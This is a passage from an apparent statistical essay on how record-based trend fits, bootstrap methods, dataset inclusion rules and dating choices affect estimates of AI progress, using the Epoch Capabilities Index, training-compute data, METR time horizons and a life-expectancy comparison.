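The break date is also fairly uncertain. The hinge has a lower BIC than the straight line for any break date from mid-October 2023 to late October 2024. With the break on 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models were released, BIC is 49.3, 2.4 higher than at the best date. That makes the September date roughly a third as likely as the April date, which is not enough to rule it out. Because no record falls between 29 February and 9 April 2024, the exact day in the 8 April estimate is not meaningful.

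Epoch AI's later table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a record instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro. If we make that swap in the original scores and keep the break on 8 April, the slopes become 8.0 and 15.9 and the BIC gap widens from 3.5 to 4.7. The swap slightly strengthens the result, although changing a record so close to the break could have weakened it a lot.

### How much of the speed-up the release rate could explain

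When the number of releases grows by a factor a each year, the running maximum rises by δ + β ln a per year instead of δ. Applying this to the ECI requires a count of releases, and the result depends heavily on which releases are included.

| Year | All models in the table | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without Gemma | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 2023 | 35 | 5 | 1 |
| 2024 | 50 | 18 | 6 |
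| 2025 | 55 | 34 | 6 |

(The table also has two models from December 2021, both of them records.)

The total number of models grew fivefold from 2022 to 2023, from 7 to 35, but only by about a quarter a year from 2023 to 2025. With an assumed scale β of 3 points, this growth would add 4.8 points a year to the slope before the break and 0.7 after it. The release rate would then have produced a slowdown, whereas Epoch AI found an acceleration. However, the jump from 7 to 35 mostly reflects how few older models have enough benchmark scores, and many of the 35 were small models that could not have set a record.

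OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set 16 of the 17 records, and the other, Megatron-Turing NLG, came from Microsoft and NVIDIA. The number of releases from the first three companies, leaving out Google's small Gemma models, grew by a factor of 1.25 from 2022 to 2023 and then by a factor of about 2.6 a year. At the same scale, this growth adds 0.7 points a year before the break and 2.9 after it. The difference of 2.2 points is a little under a third of the measured speed-up of 7.1.

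The scale would have to be nearly 10 points to explain all of the speed-up this way. That seems far too large for serious attempts at the frontier, since the records after the break typically lie within 2 points of the fitted line.

Even 2.2 may be too high. The 2025 count includes models such as GPT-5 nano and GPT-4.1 nano, which developers built to be cheap, and the formula treats each as a full attempt at the record. Extra releases also raise the record less if the upper tail of the scores is closer to normal than to Gumbel. But the count leaves out versions that developers tested privately and never released, and nobody outside the companies knows how fast their number grew.

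### What the test assumes about the points

The least-squares fit and BIC assume that the 17 scores are a fixed set of equally precise points with independent errors. Records violate all three assumptions, some more seriously than others.

The early scores are less precise than the later ones. The 90% interval is 27 points wide for Gopher and about 5 for o3. Scores before the break also lie farther from the hinge, typically by 4.3 points, compared with 1.6 after it. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for 76% of the remaining squared error. Ordinary least squares gives a point with a 27-point interval as much weight as one with a 5-point interval, so the least reliable scores determine the early slope.

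The simplest remedy is to drop the four records from before 2023, which Epoch AI says does not substantially change its conclusions. The evidence for a bend is even stronger in the 13 remaining records, where adding one cuts the squared error by 80%, from 134 to 26. But the best break now falls on or before the date of Claude 3 Opus, which leaves GPT-4 as the only record before it. The remaining records show that the frontier barely moved in the year after GPT-4 and then rose by 16 points a year. They can't show whether it had been moving slowly before GPT-4, and the older scores are too uncertain to settle that.

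An old record that was too high by luck can cause a false pause when measurement improves. This could have happened here, because the intervals shrink just as the frontier stalls. If GPT-4's 125.8 was too high by luck, later models would have needed a year to make up the error. Epoch AI's later table gives some evidence against this, since it puts GPT-4 at 126.2 with an interval half as wide. The two estimates share much of their data, so they aren't fully independent, but a score that was several points too high by luck would probably have dropped as more results came in.

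The errors are not independent because a high score keeps later, lower-scoring releases from being records. If GPT-4 had scored 3 points lower, no new model would have become a record before Claude 3 Opus, because the next best dated release in 2023 was the June version of GPT-4, at 121.9. A 4-point drop would have made that version a record. So an error in one score can change the number of points in the fit, as well as the height of one of them.

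The set of records is therefore uncertain too. Besides Claude 3 Opus's narrow win over GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus by 0.7 points and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3, both much less than the width of the intervals. BIC does not account for the chance that a different set of releases would have been the records.

### Why the bootstrap fails for maxima

The bootstrap is supposed to show how much an estimate would vary if the data were generated again. *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap* (Bickel and Freedman, 1981) proves that it works for averages and many other statistics, but also gives counter-examples. The standard counter-example is the largest value in a sample.

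The chance that one draw from n models misses the best one is 1 − 1/n, so the chance that all n draws miss it is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 0.37 unless n is very small. The other 63% of resamples include the best model, so their maximum equals the observed one. The maximum is the second-best value in about 23% of resamples and the third-best in about 9%.

GPT-4 had the best ECI score at the end of 2023, 125.8. In a bootstrap resample of the 149 models, the best score at that date is 125.8 with probability 0.63, 121.9 with probability 0.23 and 119.2 with probability 0.09. It can never be higher than 125.8, even though the developers of 2023 might have built a better model than GPT-4 if they had tried again. More data would not help, because the probability that a resample leaves out the best model stays at about 0.37 however many models there are.

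The same thing happens at every date, so the frontier of a resample never lies above the real one. On average, a resample omits about 6 of the 17 record-setters. A lower score, often with a later date, may take the place of a missing one, which shifts the slopes and the break. The interval from 1.3 to 3.1 shows how much the speed-up changes when a random third of the releases is removed. It is not a 90% confidence interval in the usual sense, and it could be too narrow or too wide.

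Resampling the 17 records directly also leaves out about 6 of them each time and fills their places with copies of the others. BIC still counts 17 points, though only about 11 are different. A hinge needs to cut the squared error by 28% to beat a straight line with 17 points, but by 35% with 11. The reported 80% win rate is therefore too favourable to the hinge.

The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* leaves points out instead of duplicating them. It drops a random 20% of METR's records thousands of times and fits a hinge to the rest each time. Half of the estimated breaks fall between February and May 2024, but the earliest 5% fall at the start of 2023 or earlier. Epoch AI's interval for the ECI also stretches back towards early 2023. A commenter with experience of piecewise regression had predicted that the location of the break would not be robust.

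A more formal remedy goes back to Bickel and Freedman's work on bootstraps whose resamples differ in size from the original sample. It draws m models instead of n, with m much smaller than n, so the observed maximum rarely appears in the resample and its exact value matters less. The last step is to rescale from the best of m to the best of n.

Resampling m observations at a time and rescaling the results works well with thousands of observations. With 149 releases and m = 30, a resample would contain about 3 of the 17 record-setters, leaving too few points to fit most hinges. The rescaling also requires a rule for how the maximum grows with the number of draws. Under the Gumbel assumption with a scale of 3 points, going from 30 to 149 draws adds 4.8 points, but a distribution with a different tail would give a different number. Methods that model every release, including those that set no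 record, don't need to resample the maximum.

### False alarms in simulated data

A direct way to judge a break test is to run it on synthetic data that has no break. Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind did this for the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

The researchers simulated models whose ability rises along a straight line with normally distributed noise, along with 30 benchmarks that get harder over time. An example run had 600 models spread evenly over ten years. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers estimated the models' abilities from their scores, fitted a hinge to the frontier and reported an acceleration whenever the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by more than a set factor.

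When the data contained no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues call their detection method "ad hoc" and recommend it as a way to flag possible accelerations for further study.

When they applied it to real scores for 179 models, they found a break in April 2024 and a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of their threshold of 2. On the ECI scale, their slopes are about 8 points a year before the break and 16 after. Epoch AI's later result unsurprisingly agrees, because the ECI uses the same method and much of the same data.

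The 38% doesn't apply directly to the later test, which depends on whether a hinge has a better BIC, not on whether the slope ratio passes a threshold. Epoch AI also had 20 months of data after its break, compared with the 2 to 3 months in which Ho and colleagues' method typically detects a real doubling, and a longer period should reduce false alarms. But the simulation favors the test by having models arrive at a constant rate, with normal noise of constant size. This leaves out growth in releases, heavy tails and improving measurement. No published simulation appears to measure how often a hinge finds a false break in a running maximum when these conditions vary.

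AI companies use the same kind of fit to watch for a speed-up caused by AI itself. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic fits two joined lines to its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Globaia reports that METR has also used Anthropic's index to assess acceleration at the company, and got a higher figure than Anthropic had published, mainly because it included newer unreleased models.

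### Epoch AI's study of April 2026

In April 2026, Epoch AI instead tested which curve best predicts scores the analyst has not yet seen. It ran the test on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one it built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. The ECI series starts with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, so Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG no longer affect it.

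The study compared eight curves. One is a straight line, and another can bend once if that improves the BIC. Five accelerate smoothly, ranging from one slightly faster than linear to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The eighth has separate lines for reasoning models and other models.

Epoch AI compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the later scores. It then added one observation at a time, refitting and predicting again until the data ran out. Before comparing the curves, it chose as its main measure the average size of the errors within six months of the last fitted point. It also repeated the comparison with one observation or a block of days left out, to see whether the ranking depended on a few points.

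The two separate lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models show a one-off jump and then a trend 2 to 3 times as fast. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such tasks. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a test could easily miss a real break. The other three series consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

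Cross-validation guards against overfitting better than BIC does, because a hinge fitted to noise would usually predict the next records badly. However, cross-validation does not show why the frontier got steeper. If releases multiplied while the typical model improved no faster than before, the frontier would still climb faster, and a steeper curve would predict it better for as long as releases kept multiplying. The test can help predict where the best score will be in six months, which is what most readers of such charts want to know, but it can't show whether developers are improving their methods faster.

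### What interpolation corrects

One of the study's four versions of the data connects the records with straight lines to give a value for every day. Epoch AI added it to keep frequent releases from looking like faster progress, but it only partly prevents this.

A line fitted to the records gives every record the same weight, so periods with many records influence it more. Interpolation gives every day the same weight. In the 17-record series, the four early records make up almost a quarter of the points but cover only 97 of the 1,442 days. The gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus covers 352 days but contains no records.

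Fitting the hinge to the interpolated values, with the break still on 8 April 2024, gives slopes of 6.1 points a year before the break and 15.1 after it, instead of 8.3 and 15.5. This raises the speed-up from a factor of 1.85 to 2.5. Interpolation was meant to guard against exaggerating the acceleration, but here it increases the estimate because it gives the long pause more weight than the early climb.

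Interpolating between records does not change their height, so if more attempts or noisier scores push the best score up, the interpolated line passes through the same inflated points. In the earlier example with a drift of 8 points and releases that quadruple every year, the running maximum climbs 12.2 points a year whether or not the analyst fills in the days between records.

Interpolation also creates observations that do not exist. For October 2023, it gives the frontier a score that no model had, calculated partly from a model released four months later. If the analyst uses BIC on the daily values, n rises from 17 to 1,442 with no new measurements, and a bend needs to cut the squared error by only 1% to be selected, instead of 28%. Carrying each record forward has the same effect on n and turns the pauses into flat steps with sudden jumps between them. In Epoch AI's study, the inflated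 n affects only the curve that includes a bend if BIC favors it, because the ranking of the eight curves uses prediction errors.

The test that uses only the named releases from three companies comes closest to an independent check, but companies choose which models get a new main version number, and they probably tend to choose the ones that did well.

### The September 2026 update

By September 2026, Epoch AI had stopped looking for a break date and instead fitted one line to the records among reasoning models and another to the records among all other models, using only models from 2023 onwards. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line rises 6. Epoch AI counted every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and every later model as reasoning.

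This separation keeps some releases that the overall frontier series drops. Five of the ten non-reasoning records never held the overall top score, because a reasoning model was already ahead when they came out (o1-mini for the first four, o1 for GPT-4.5). The uncertainty estimates are also better, because Epoch AI re-estimated the index 500 times and fitted the trends to each version. The intervals therefore allow for errors in the scores, including errors that change which models are records. They still do not allow for the other models that developers might have released.

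The slope of 6 depends heavily on GPT-4. Epoch AI starts the non-reasoning line there because it considers GPT-4 the first true frontier model in the standard dataset. The next non-reasoning record, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and was only 0.3 points higher in the updated scores. A line through the nine non-reasoning records from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 climbs 10.8 points a year.

With GPT-4 included, reasoning models improved more than twice as fast as other models. Without it, they improved about 1.3 times as fast, and most of the change in pace came before the first reasoning model existed. There is no good reason to exclude GPT-4, since the model and the pause after it were real. But one release well ahead of its time, at the start of a short series, is enough to change both the estimated size of the acceleration and the explanation for it.

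## How the rules for admitting models move the slope and the break

GPT-4 alone changed the estimated size of the acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers choose which models to include in a dataset before they fit a trend, and that choice can change the trend just as much. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is a good example because researchers have measured its growth under several inclusion rules since 2018.

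Epoch AI's database of AI models had 3,545 entries in June 2026. Epoch marks a model as notable if it set the state of the art on a recognised benchmark, has more than 5,000 citations, cost more than $1 million to train, has more than a million monthly users, or matters to the history of the field. Staff can also mark a model as notable if they consider it equally important.

Epoch AI defines two more sets by compute alone. Large-scale models used more than 10^23 FLOP. Frontier models were among the largest at the time of their release, defined as the top ten in Epoch AI's July 2026 description and the top five by November. A model that ranked fifth at its release qualifies without setting a record, so this set is not a frontier series in the sense used so far.

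Most inclusion rules belong to one of five types:

| Rule | Example | Likely effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Record on a benchmark | Epoch AI's notable models | The mix of models changes whenever researchers take up or drop a benchmark |
| Top k at release | Epoch AI's frontier models | The start-up effect lasts longer |
| Fixed threshold | 10^23 FLOP or $1 million | A straight trend looks slow at first, then seems to accelerate |
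| Reputation | 5,000 citations | Cheap recent models are missing, so the trend is too steep at the end |
| Measured if probably near the frontier | METR's time horizons | The full series shrinks towards the frontier series |

### A fixed threshold

Suppose the base-10 logarithm of training compute has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean rises by 1 a year. The typical model then uses ten times as much compute each year. The dataset admits only models above 10^23 FLOP. If the true mean is μ, the mean of the admitted models is

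μ + φ(23 − μ) / (1 − Φ(23 − μ))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of a point.

| True mean | Share of models admitted | Mean of the admitted models | Slope at that point, as a share of the true slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 16% | 23.5 | 20% |
| 23 | 50% | 23.8 | 36% |
| 24 | 84% | 24.3 | 63% |
| 25 | 98% | 25.1 | 89% |

The admitted models seem to grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 3.1-fold in the second and 5.9-fold in the third, although the typical model grew tenfold every year. At first, only exceptionally large models pass the threshold. As models across the field grow, the threshold excludes fewer of them, and the observed trend approaches the true one.

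For a normal distribution, the share in the last column equals the variance of the admitted models divided by the variance of all models. If the spread of the admitted models grows over time, the threshold may therefore be bending the trend. The distortion lasts longer when the distribution is wider. With a standard deviation of 2, each step in the table would take two years. Real compute figures probably vary more than those in this example, since Epoch AI's straight-line fit to 428 notable models accounts for only 60% of the variance.

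That set of 428 models shows what the threshold does in practice:

| Year | Notable models with known compute | Median FLOP | Of these, above 10^23 | Median FLOP of those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 62 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 8 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| 2022 | 59 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 21 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 2023 | 64 | 7.2 × 10^22 | 28 | 6.9 × 10^23 |
| 2024 | 54 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 46 | 4.1 × 10^24 |

The median of the models above the threshold fell by a quarter in 2022, roughly doubled in 2023 and grew sixfold in 2024, much as in the worked example. Over the three years it grew about 8.5-fold, while the median of all notable models grew about 270-fold.

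The median of all notable models is also a poor basis for comparison. It rose about 44-fold in 2024 alone, when the number of notable models below the threshold fell from 36 to 8. The other rules had probably stopped admitting small models, since developers certainly didn't stop training them that year.

The threshold also distorts the release rate. The number of models above 10^23 FLOP grew from 8 to 46 in three years, while the total number of notable models fell slightly. An analyst who used the count above the threshold to correct for more frequent releases would be correcting for an increase that may never have happened. These problems mainly affect analyses that use every release. The frontier series avoids both, because the record-setters have all been above 10^23 FLOP since late 2019.

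Combining rules excludes more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, only 156 of which were notable.

To qualify on cost, a model must now cost at least $1 million or 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater, so the cutoff began to rise once the most expensive model passed $100 million. A cutoff that rises as fast as the typical model's cost excludes the same share of models every year and leaves the slope unchanged. This one rises with the record cost instead, so it has the problems of a running maximum, including a tendency to rise faster when more models are released. The effect is probably small, because a cheap model can still qualify in other ways.

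### The largest models at release

If compute didn't grow, the nth release would be among the k largest so far with probability k/n, compared with 1/n for a record. Out of 100 releases, about 33 would rank in the top ten when released, 20 in the top five, and 5 would set a record. The extra points from a top-k rule make a hinge fit less dependent on any one model.

A top-ten rule doesn't remove the start-up effect, because the first ten releases enter the list however small they are. With an exponential spread of scale β and no drift, the average size of an admitted release stays level for the first ten releases, then rises by 2.3β by the hundredth release, quickly at first and then more slowly. A hinge fit could therefore find a speed-up near the tenth release or a slowdown some time later. A running maximum would show only the slowdown.

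Growth in the number of releases also adds as much to the long-run slope of a top-k list as to that of the record. If releases grow by a factor a per period, the fifth- and tenth-largest models eventually rise by δ + β ln a per period, the same as the largest, and stay a constant distance below it on average. For a Gumbel spread, the fifth-largest is on average about 0.75β above the tenth-largest. Changing the definition from the top ten to the top five therefore raises the line without changing its eventual slope. If someone joined data from before and after the change, the step would look like progress.

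### Benchmarks and citations

Epoch AI recognises a benchmark if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Each benchmark has its own running maximum, so the first model on a new benchmark sets a record automatically. The number of models that enter this way therefore depends on how many benchmarks researchers use and how new those benchmarks are.

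When researchers lose interest in a benchmark used mostly for models that use little compute, those models stop entering the data, and the average compute of the admitted models rises even if nobody uses more compute. WikiText-2, a small test of how well a model predicts text, is an example. Eleven models in Epoch AI's compute data, dated from August 2017 to December 2019, have the benchmark in their names, and only two more appear after 2019. Nine of those eleven used less than a hundredth of the compute of BERT-Large, a prominent language model from 2018.

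Specialised records also make the data very uneven. The same series includes PeptideBERT, a small biology model from August 2023, and GPT-4, which used about 400 million times as much compute.

A citation threshold favours older models because citations take years to accumulate. A paper that gains 500 citations a year passes 1,000 after two years and 5,000 after ten. (Epoch AI's documentation sets the threshold at 5,000, but its database page still lists 1,000.) An influential but cheap model from 2015 can qualify today, while a similar one from 2024 can't until its paper collects more citations. Recent models therefore get in mostly through cost, use or benchmark results, and the first two favour big models. This makes the last few years of a trend look too steep. The bias fades for any given year as its papers collect citations, but then affects newer ones.

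Delays in data collection have a similar effect. Epoch AI usually adds the best-known models within days but can take months to add less prominent ones.

Secrecy also keeps models out of a compute trend, because a model can't be included if nobody can estimate its compute. According to Epoch AI, 70 notable models in 2023 involved a new training run, and 44 of them had compute estimates. The yearly number of models with estimates had grown by 18% a year since 2010, compared with 12% for all notable models, but it had fallen slightly since 2021. If that fall came entirely from reporting lag, the better estimate of growth would be 25% a year, the rate up to 2021.

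All of these growth rates imply small release-rate effects. With the spread in the threshold example and a Gumbel tail, 12% growth would add 0.09 powers of ten a year to the slope of the record, and 25% growth would add 0.17. The record for training compute has risen by about 0.72 powers of ten a year.

### Four histories of training compute

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, or grown roughly elevenfold a year. They selected well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. OpenAI later added older systems and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, which put the break in that year.

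In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used a wider set of 123 milestone systems and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and every 6 months after. They also identified a separate group of large-scale models, starting in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models and doubled only about every 10 months. They selected this group by picking models that used far more compute than others of the same period. That rule is likely to produce a gap between the two groups even if compute varies smoothly from small models to large ones.

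Epoch AI's 2024 report, *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, estimated growth in training compute for several subsets of models. Compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year from 2010. For models in the top ten at release, it grew about 5.3-fold a year over the whole period but only 4.2-fold a year from 2018. For recent large language models and the models of leading companies, it grew about 4- to 5-fold a year.

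Epoch AI's headline figure is now 4.4 times a year since 2010, although the regression it publishes with the data shows 4.7, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Epoch AI notes that different subsets have somewhat different trends.

The last row of the table below uses only the models in Epoch AI's current data that set a record for compute, counting the largest when several came out on the same day.

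| Models admitted | Growth per year | Break |
|---|---|---|
| Largest runs, OpenAI, 2012 to 2017 | about 11x | 2012, after a slower start |
| Milestone systems, Sevilla and colleagues, from 2010 | about 4x | 2010, and a separate large-scale group from late 2015 |
| Notable models, Epoch AI, 2010 to 2024 | 4.1x | None |
| Top ten at release, Epoch AI, 2010 to 2024 | 5.3x | Slowdown to 4.2x from 2018 |
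| 428 notable models, Epoch AI, 2010 to 2025 | 4.4x or 4.7x | None |
| 28 record-setters among those 428 | 5.3x | About 11x until September 2016, about 5x after |

The last two rows use the same estimates of compute. A straight line through all the models suggests steady growth, while the records suggest a clear slowdown. Up to September 2016, the records grew at almost exactly the pace OpenAI reported in 2018, but they rose only about threefold in the three years to September 2019.

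Part of the fast early growth is a start-up effect. Epoch AI's analysis begins in 2010, and the record rose 150-fold in the first four and a half months. Starting in 2012, as OpenAI did, lowers the early growth rate to about 9.4-fold a year, still nearly twice the later pace.

The compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, strongly affects which models count as record-setters. OpenAI's chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, at more than 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Epoch AI's current estimate is only about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute. The two estimates probably differ in how they count the computation for the self-play games. AlphaGo Zero set no record by Epoch AI's estimate, but by OpenAI's it would have held the record from October 2017 until GPT-3 arrived in May 2020, and four of the other 28 record-setters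 would drop out.

Restricting the data to one company can change the trend even more. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, OpenAI's training compute grew about 17,000-fold in two years. From GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, it grew about 680-fold in almost five years, or 3.9-fold a year. A trend fitted only to OpenAI's numbered models would show a sharp slowdown in 2020, when the company had caught up with the largest training runs anywhere and its compute could no longer grow faster than the frontier.

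### Which models METR measures

In METR's first set of time horizons, 17 of the 33 models set records, or about half. In version 1.1, which uses the larger task suite, 11 of 14 did, or nearly four-fifths. METR left out models far from the frontier, some that were no longer publicly available, and some that would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

If METR guesses correctly which models are far from the frontier, leaving them out doesn't affect the records. Leaving out a model that would have set a record is a more serious risk. A later model that beats the old record but not the unmeasured model would wrongly count as a record, and the frontier would seem to reach a given level later than it did. In its May 2026 list, METR named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. It has since measured other public models, and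 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* to examine how far AI could speed up AI research.

The doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth between the two versions. METR attributes this to the new tasks, but the set of models changed too, so model selection could in principle explain some of the difference.

The change in which models are admitted explains very little of the fall in doubling time between the two versions. METR lists estimates under both versions for seven models, released between March 2023 and November 2025. A line fitted to these seven gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old estimates and 138 days with the new ones. This 21% fall matches the one in METR's own comparison, so METR is right to attribute it to the tasks.

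The choice of starting year matters far more. With the new estimates, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. If the analyst adds GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, for which only the old estimates exist, the doubling time is 196 days. Mixing old and new estimates may itself create a bend in the trend. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell in version 1.1, and those for the three older models might well have fallen too if they had been redone. If so, their old estimates are too high, and the early part of the combined trend is too flat.

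An analysis on LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, compares time horizon growth of about 10 times a year with about 3 times a year before 2024. The faster rate matches a doubling time of about 110 days, which METR found for models since 2024 with the old task suite. With the new suite, growth since 2024 is about 17 times a year.

The re-analysis of METR's records described earlier most often placed the break in early 2024, before the first reasoning model, and put several non-reasoning models on the faster trend. Its author later added models that had set no record, fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and concluded that reasoning models probably explained the change.

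### How dates decide which models are records

Epoch AI keeps a copy of METR's first set of estimates, with a date for each of the 33 models. The date for GPT-3.5 is 18 September 2023, when OpenAI released the version that METR tested. But METR treats GPT-3.5 as a model from before 2023, and the date in Epoch AI's ECI table is March 2022.

GPT-3.5 has a time horizon of about 36 seconds. If it is dated to 2022, it sets a record, because GPT-3's horizon is only 9 seconds. If it is dated to 2023, it comes six months after GPT-4, whose horizon is more than 5 minutes, so it drops out of the frontier series.

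GPT-4o has the same problem. METR tested the November 2024 version, whose horizon of 9.2 minutes was well below the record then. But OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, when 9.2 minutes would have been a record. Epoch AI's dates give 15 records among the 33 models, counting two set by models released on the same day, compared with METR's 17. The missing two are presumably GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

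The table below shows how these choices change the trend since 2023 in the first set of estimates.

| Models since 2023 | Number | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Records, with GPT-4o dated May 2024 | 14 | 166 days |
| Records, with GPT-4o dated November 2024 | 13 | 172 days |
| All measured models except GPT-3.5 | 30 | 158 days |
| All measured models, with GPT-3.5 dated September 2023 | 31 | 143 days |

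The first row nearly reproduces METR's published figure of 165 days. Moving GPT-4o's date lengthens the doubling time only slightly. Moving GPT-3.5's date has a larger effect in the full series, because it puts the weakest model near the start of the period and steepens the whole line.

The full series grows at least as fast as the records here, even though it includes many weaker models. The weakest of them, apart from GPT-3.5, was released in 2024, and the weaker models from 2025 did much better. METR didn't choose these models at random, so this comparison is weak evidence of how quickly a typical model improved.

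Over the full period since 2019, the choice of dates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o hardly changes the records' doubling time, which is 184 days with the earlier dates and 188 days with the later ones.

### Unreleased models

Almost every public chart of AI progress includes only models that the public can use or at least read about. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, went further. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), citing a post by co-founder Sam McCandlish, reports that the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models.

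METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the speed-up since October 2025 on Anthropic's own capability index was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributed the difference to the newer unreleased models in METR's data.

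The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small next to that interval, but the extra models may still affect how an analyst reads the chart. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone with only the public models could explain the data with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule out this explanation.

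Adding unreleased models can also cause a false speed-up if the analyst dates them differently from released ones. Suppose an index rises steadily by 15 points a year and a developer finishes each model three months before releasing it. If the analyst dates released models by their release and unreleased ones by when the developer finished them, the unreleased models will be almost 4 points above the old trend. Over the last year of the chart, this would look like a speed-up of about 25%. Using the date of the first internal test for every model avoids the problem, but usually only the developer knows those dates.

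According to Infobae, METR cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Record life expectancy

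Demographers have had a similar dispute over a much longer record series. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), Oeppen and Vaupel tracked the highest female life expectancy in any country for each year since 1840. The leading country changed several times, but the record rose in an almost perfectly straight line, by about three months a year, from around 45 years in 1840 to around 85 in 2000. They argued that experts had repeatedly been wrong to predict a ceiling on life expectancy, and that the straight line was a better guide to the future.

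Vallin and Meslé re-examined the series in *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies* (2009). They were stricter about which countries' data to accept and found a trend line with several bends. The record rose slowly for much of the nineteenth century, much faster from the 1880s until about 1960, and somewhat more slowly after that. They linked the segments to stages in the history of health, such as the control of infectious diseases and later of heart disease.

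Such a choice matters most in early data, because few countries kept reliable records and one doubtful series can set the maximum for decades. In Oeppen and Vaupel's data, New Zealand held the record for much of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but its figures covered only the non-Māori population. Including this favoured part of the population raises the record in the years when Vallin and Meslé see the slow segment end. Without it, the record starts lower and has to rise faster to reach the same level by 1960.

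The number of countries with usable data also grew over the period, which pushes up the maximum even if no country improves. If it grew eightfold and life expectancy in the leading countries had a scale of 1.5 years, the extra countries would account for about 3 of the 40 years gained. That is a small part of the gain, and a forecaster would care more about the most recent slope. In Vallin and Meslé's version, that slope is less steep than the one just before it, whereas Oeppen and Vaupel's line gives no reason to expect a slowdown.

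## Using the releases that set no record: censored likelihood and record-count tests

Even with a sound inclusion rule, a line fitted to records ignores the releases that set none, although each one is evidence about the trend. Statisticians studying athletics faced this problem in the 1980s because they often had only a list of records.

Smith (1988) solved this problem in *Forecasting Records by Maximum Likelihood* by treating years without a record as censored data. A censored value is known only to lie above or below some limit. If a patient is still alive when a medical trial ends, for example, the doctors know only that the patient survived at least that long. In a year without a record, Smith uses only the fact that the year's best performance fell short of the standing record.

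### The likelihood

The likelihood of a model is the probability (or probability density) that it gives to the observed data, and maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make it as large as possible. Suppose release i comes out at date t_i, and its score is a random draw with density f and cumulative distribution F around a trend with drift δ. A record with score x_i contributes the density at that score. A release that sets no record contributes the probability of scoring below the standing record r_i. The likelihood is the product of all these terms:

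L = Π f(x_i − δt_i) over the records × Π F(r_i − δt_i) over the other releases

The analyst needs the number and dates of the non-records but not their scores. A release that narrowly missed the record, such as GPT-4 Turbo, therefore counts the same as one that fell far short, such as StableLM. This discards information, but it prevents the very low scores of small models from lowering the estimated trend.

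With Gumbel releases, let z_i = (x_i − m − δt_i)/β, using the standing record instead of x_i for a non-record, and let w_i = e^(−z_i). With R records, the logarithm of the likelihood is

ln L = −R ln β − Σ z_i (records only) − Σ w_i (all releases)

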